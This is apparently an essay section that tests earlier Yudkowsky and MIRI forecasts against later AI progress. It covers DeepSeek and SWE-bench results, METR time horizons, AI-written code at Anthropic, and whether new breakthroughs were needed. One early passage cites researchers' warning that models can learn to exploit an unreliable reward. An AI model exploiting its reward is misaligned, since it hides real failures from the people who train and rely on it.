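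In *Entry #3*, a post on a developer's blog, Sans accused Silver and Sutton of dismissing serious obstacles and using speculative language that encourages people to see AI systems as human. Their proposal does have to overcome the two problems that Go did not pose. First, feedback can be slow, since a fitness adviser may have to wait months to see whether its advice worked. Second, the reward can be unreliable. Guo and colleagues warn that models can learn to exploit such a reward, and they regard large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing as unsolved. User feedback could correct some errors, but the user would have to notice them.

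Silver appears to have committed his career to the idea. According to *learning from experience* (2026), a post on a personal website, he has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company with reported initial funding of about a billion dollars.

### Did programming ability jump?

The next sign Yudkowsky had suggested in January 2016 was a sudden jump in AI's programming ability, to tasks that people had thought impossibly difficult for it. AI has clearly reached that level, though perhaps not in a sudden jump.

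DeepSeek's results show how much the answer depends on the test. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and the two R1 models share a base model. Codeforces hosts programming contests and rates players on a scale like Elo. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing software.

| Model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,134 | 42.0% |
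| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 1,444 | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,029 | 49.2% |

DeepSeek published V3 and R1 about a month apart. R1's Codeforces rating was 895 points higher than V3's, but its score on SWE-bench Verified was only about seven percentage points higher. Guo and colleagues explain that they did little reinforcement learning on large software tasks because testing each change takes a long time. The contest result was also largely DeepSeek catching up rather than a jump for the whole field, since OpenAI's o1 model had come out before R1 and did about equally well at mathematics.

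SWE-bench Verified has become a poor guide to later progress. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its problems, mostly ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems (16% of the full set), had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower scores and earlier exposure raises them, but the errors don't simply cancel out.

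METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has a longer record. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks mostly involve software. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put the horizon at no less than 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

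These figures have flaws too. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A model that succeeds half the time may also fail too often to work unsupervised.

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but growth sped up to a doubling every 89 days from 2024 onwards in METR's January data. Even this faster growth is different from a jump like AlphaGo's. By Christiano's estimate of the earlier rate of progress in Go, the version that beat Fan Hui was about six years ahead of Crazy Stone. At a doubling every seven months, six years of progress in a single step would increase the horizon more than a thousandfold. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, it grew 61-fold over 29 months, with several other models in between. These measurements start in 2019, however, so they can't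 rule out a jump in the three years after Yudkowsky's post.

AI use in programming has risen more abruptly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and it measures the amount of code rather than its value. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

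A steady rise in ability could produce this sudden change in use. Programmers have little reason to hand over a task until a model does it well enough, and then they may hand over many tasks at once. Yudkowsky was right that AI would soon do surprising things in programming, but the best measurements don't show the kind of jump he described.

### Did AI need fewer breakthroughs?

Later results give considerable support to MIRI's April 2017 inference from AlphaGo that AI would need fewer conceptual breakthroughs to rival people in other domains. MuZero extended AlphaZero's method to Atari games, and AlphaProof extended it to mathematics. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was in some ways simpler than either, since it was trained without search, a value model or human-written solutions, and its reasoning still improved. Guo and colleagues concluded that further progress depends on hard questions, a reliable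 way of checking answers and enough computation. These are resources rather than new concepts. By September 2026, leading models could also learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

Some important ideas arrived after MIRI's statement. About six weeks later, Google researchers published the transformer, which nearly all language models use. Developers then had to discover that training a model to predict huge amounts of text gives it broad abilities, and that reinforcement learning works well when applied to such a model. These discoveries don't refute MIRI's statement, which only lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs were missing, but they do show that scaling up AlphaGo's methods would not have been enough.

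Another objection is that AI has not yet matched people across most domains, so nobody knows how many ideas are still missing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes LeCun calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Silver and Sutton are more optimistic and think that current technology is a strong enough foundation "with appropriately chosen algorithms," though finding those algorithms could take a breakthrough or two.

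The answer depends on what counts as a significant breakthrough, a term MIRI left undefined. On a strict definition, AlphaGo contained no breakthrough because it combined familiar methods. The transformer may not count either, since researchers were already using its central mechanism, attention, in other networks. By that standard, AI has come a long way since 2017 with few or no breakthroughs, as MIRI expected. A looser definition would include the transformer, but it would also include AlphaGo's value network, so Go would no longer be an example of AI beating people without a breakthrough. Anyone who wants to credit MIRI's inference therefore has to use the strict definition throughout.
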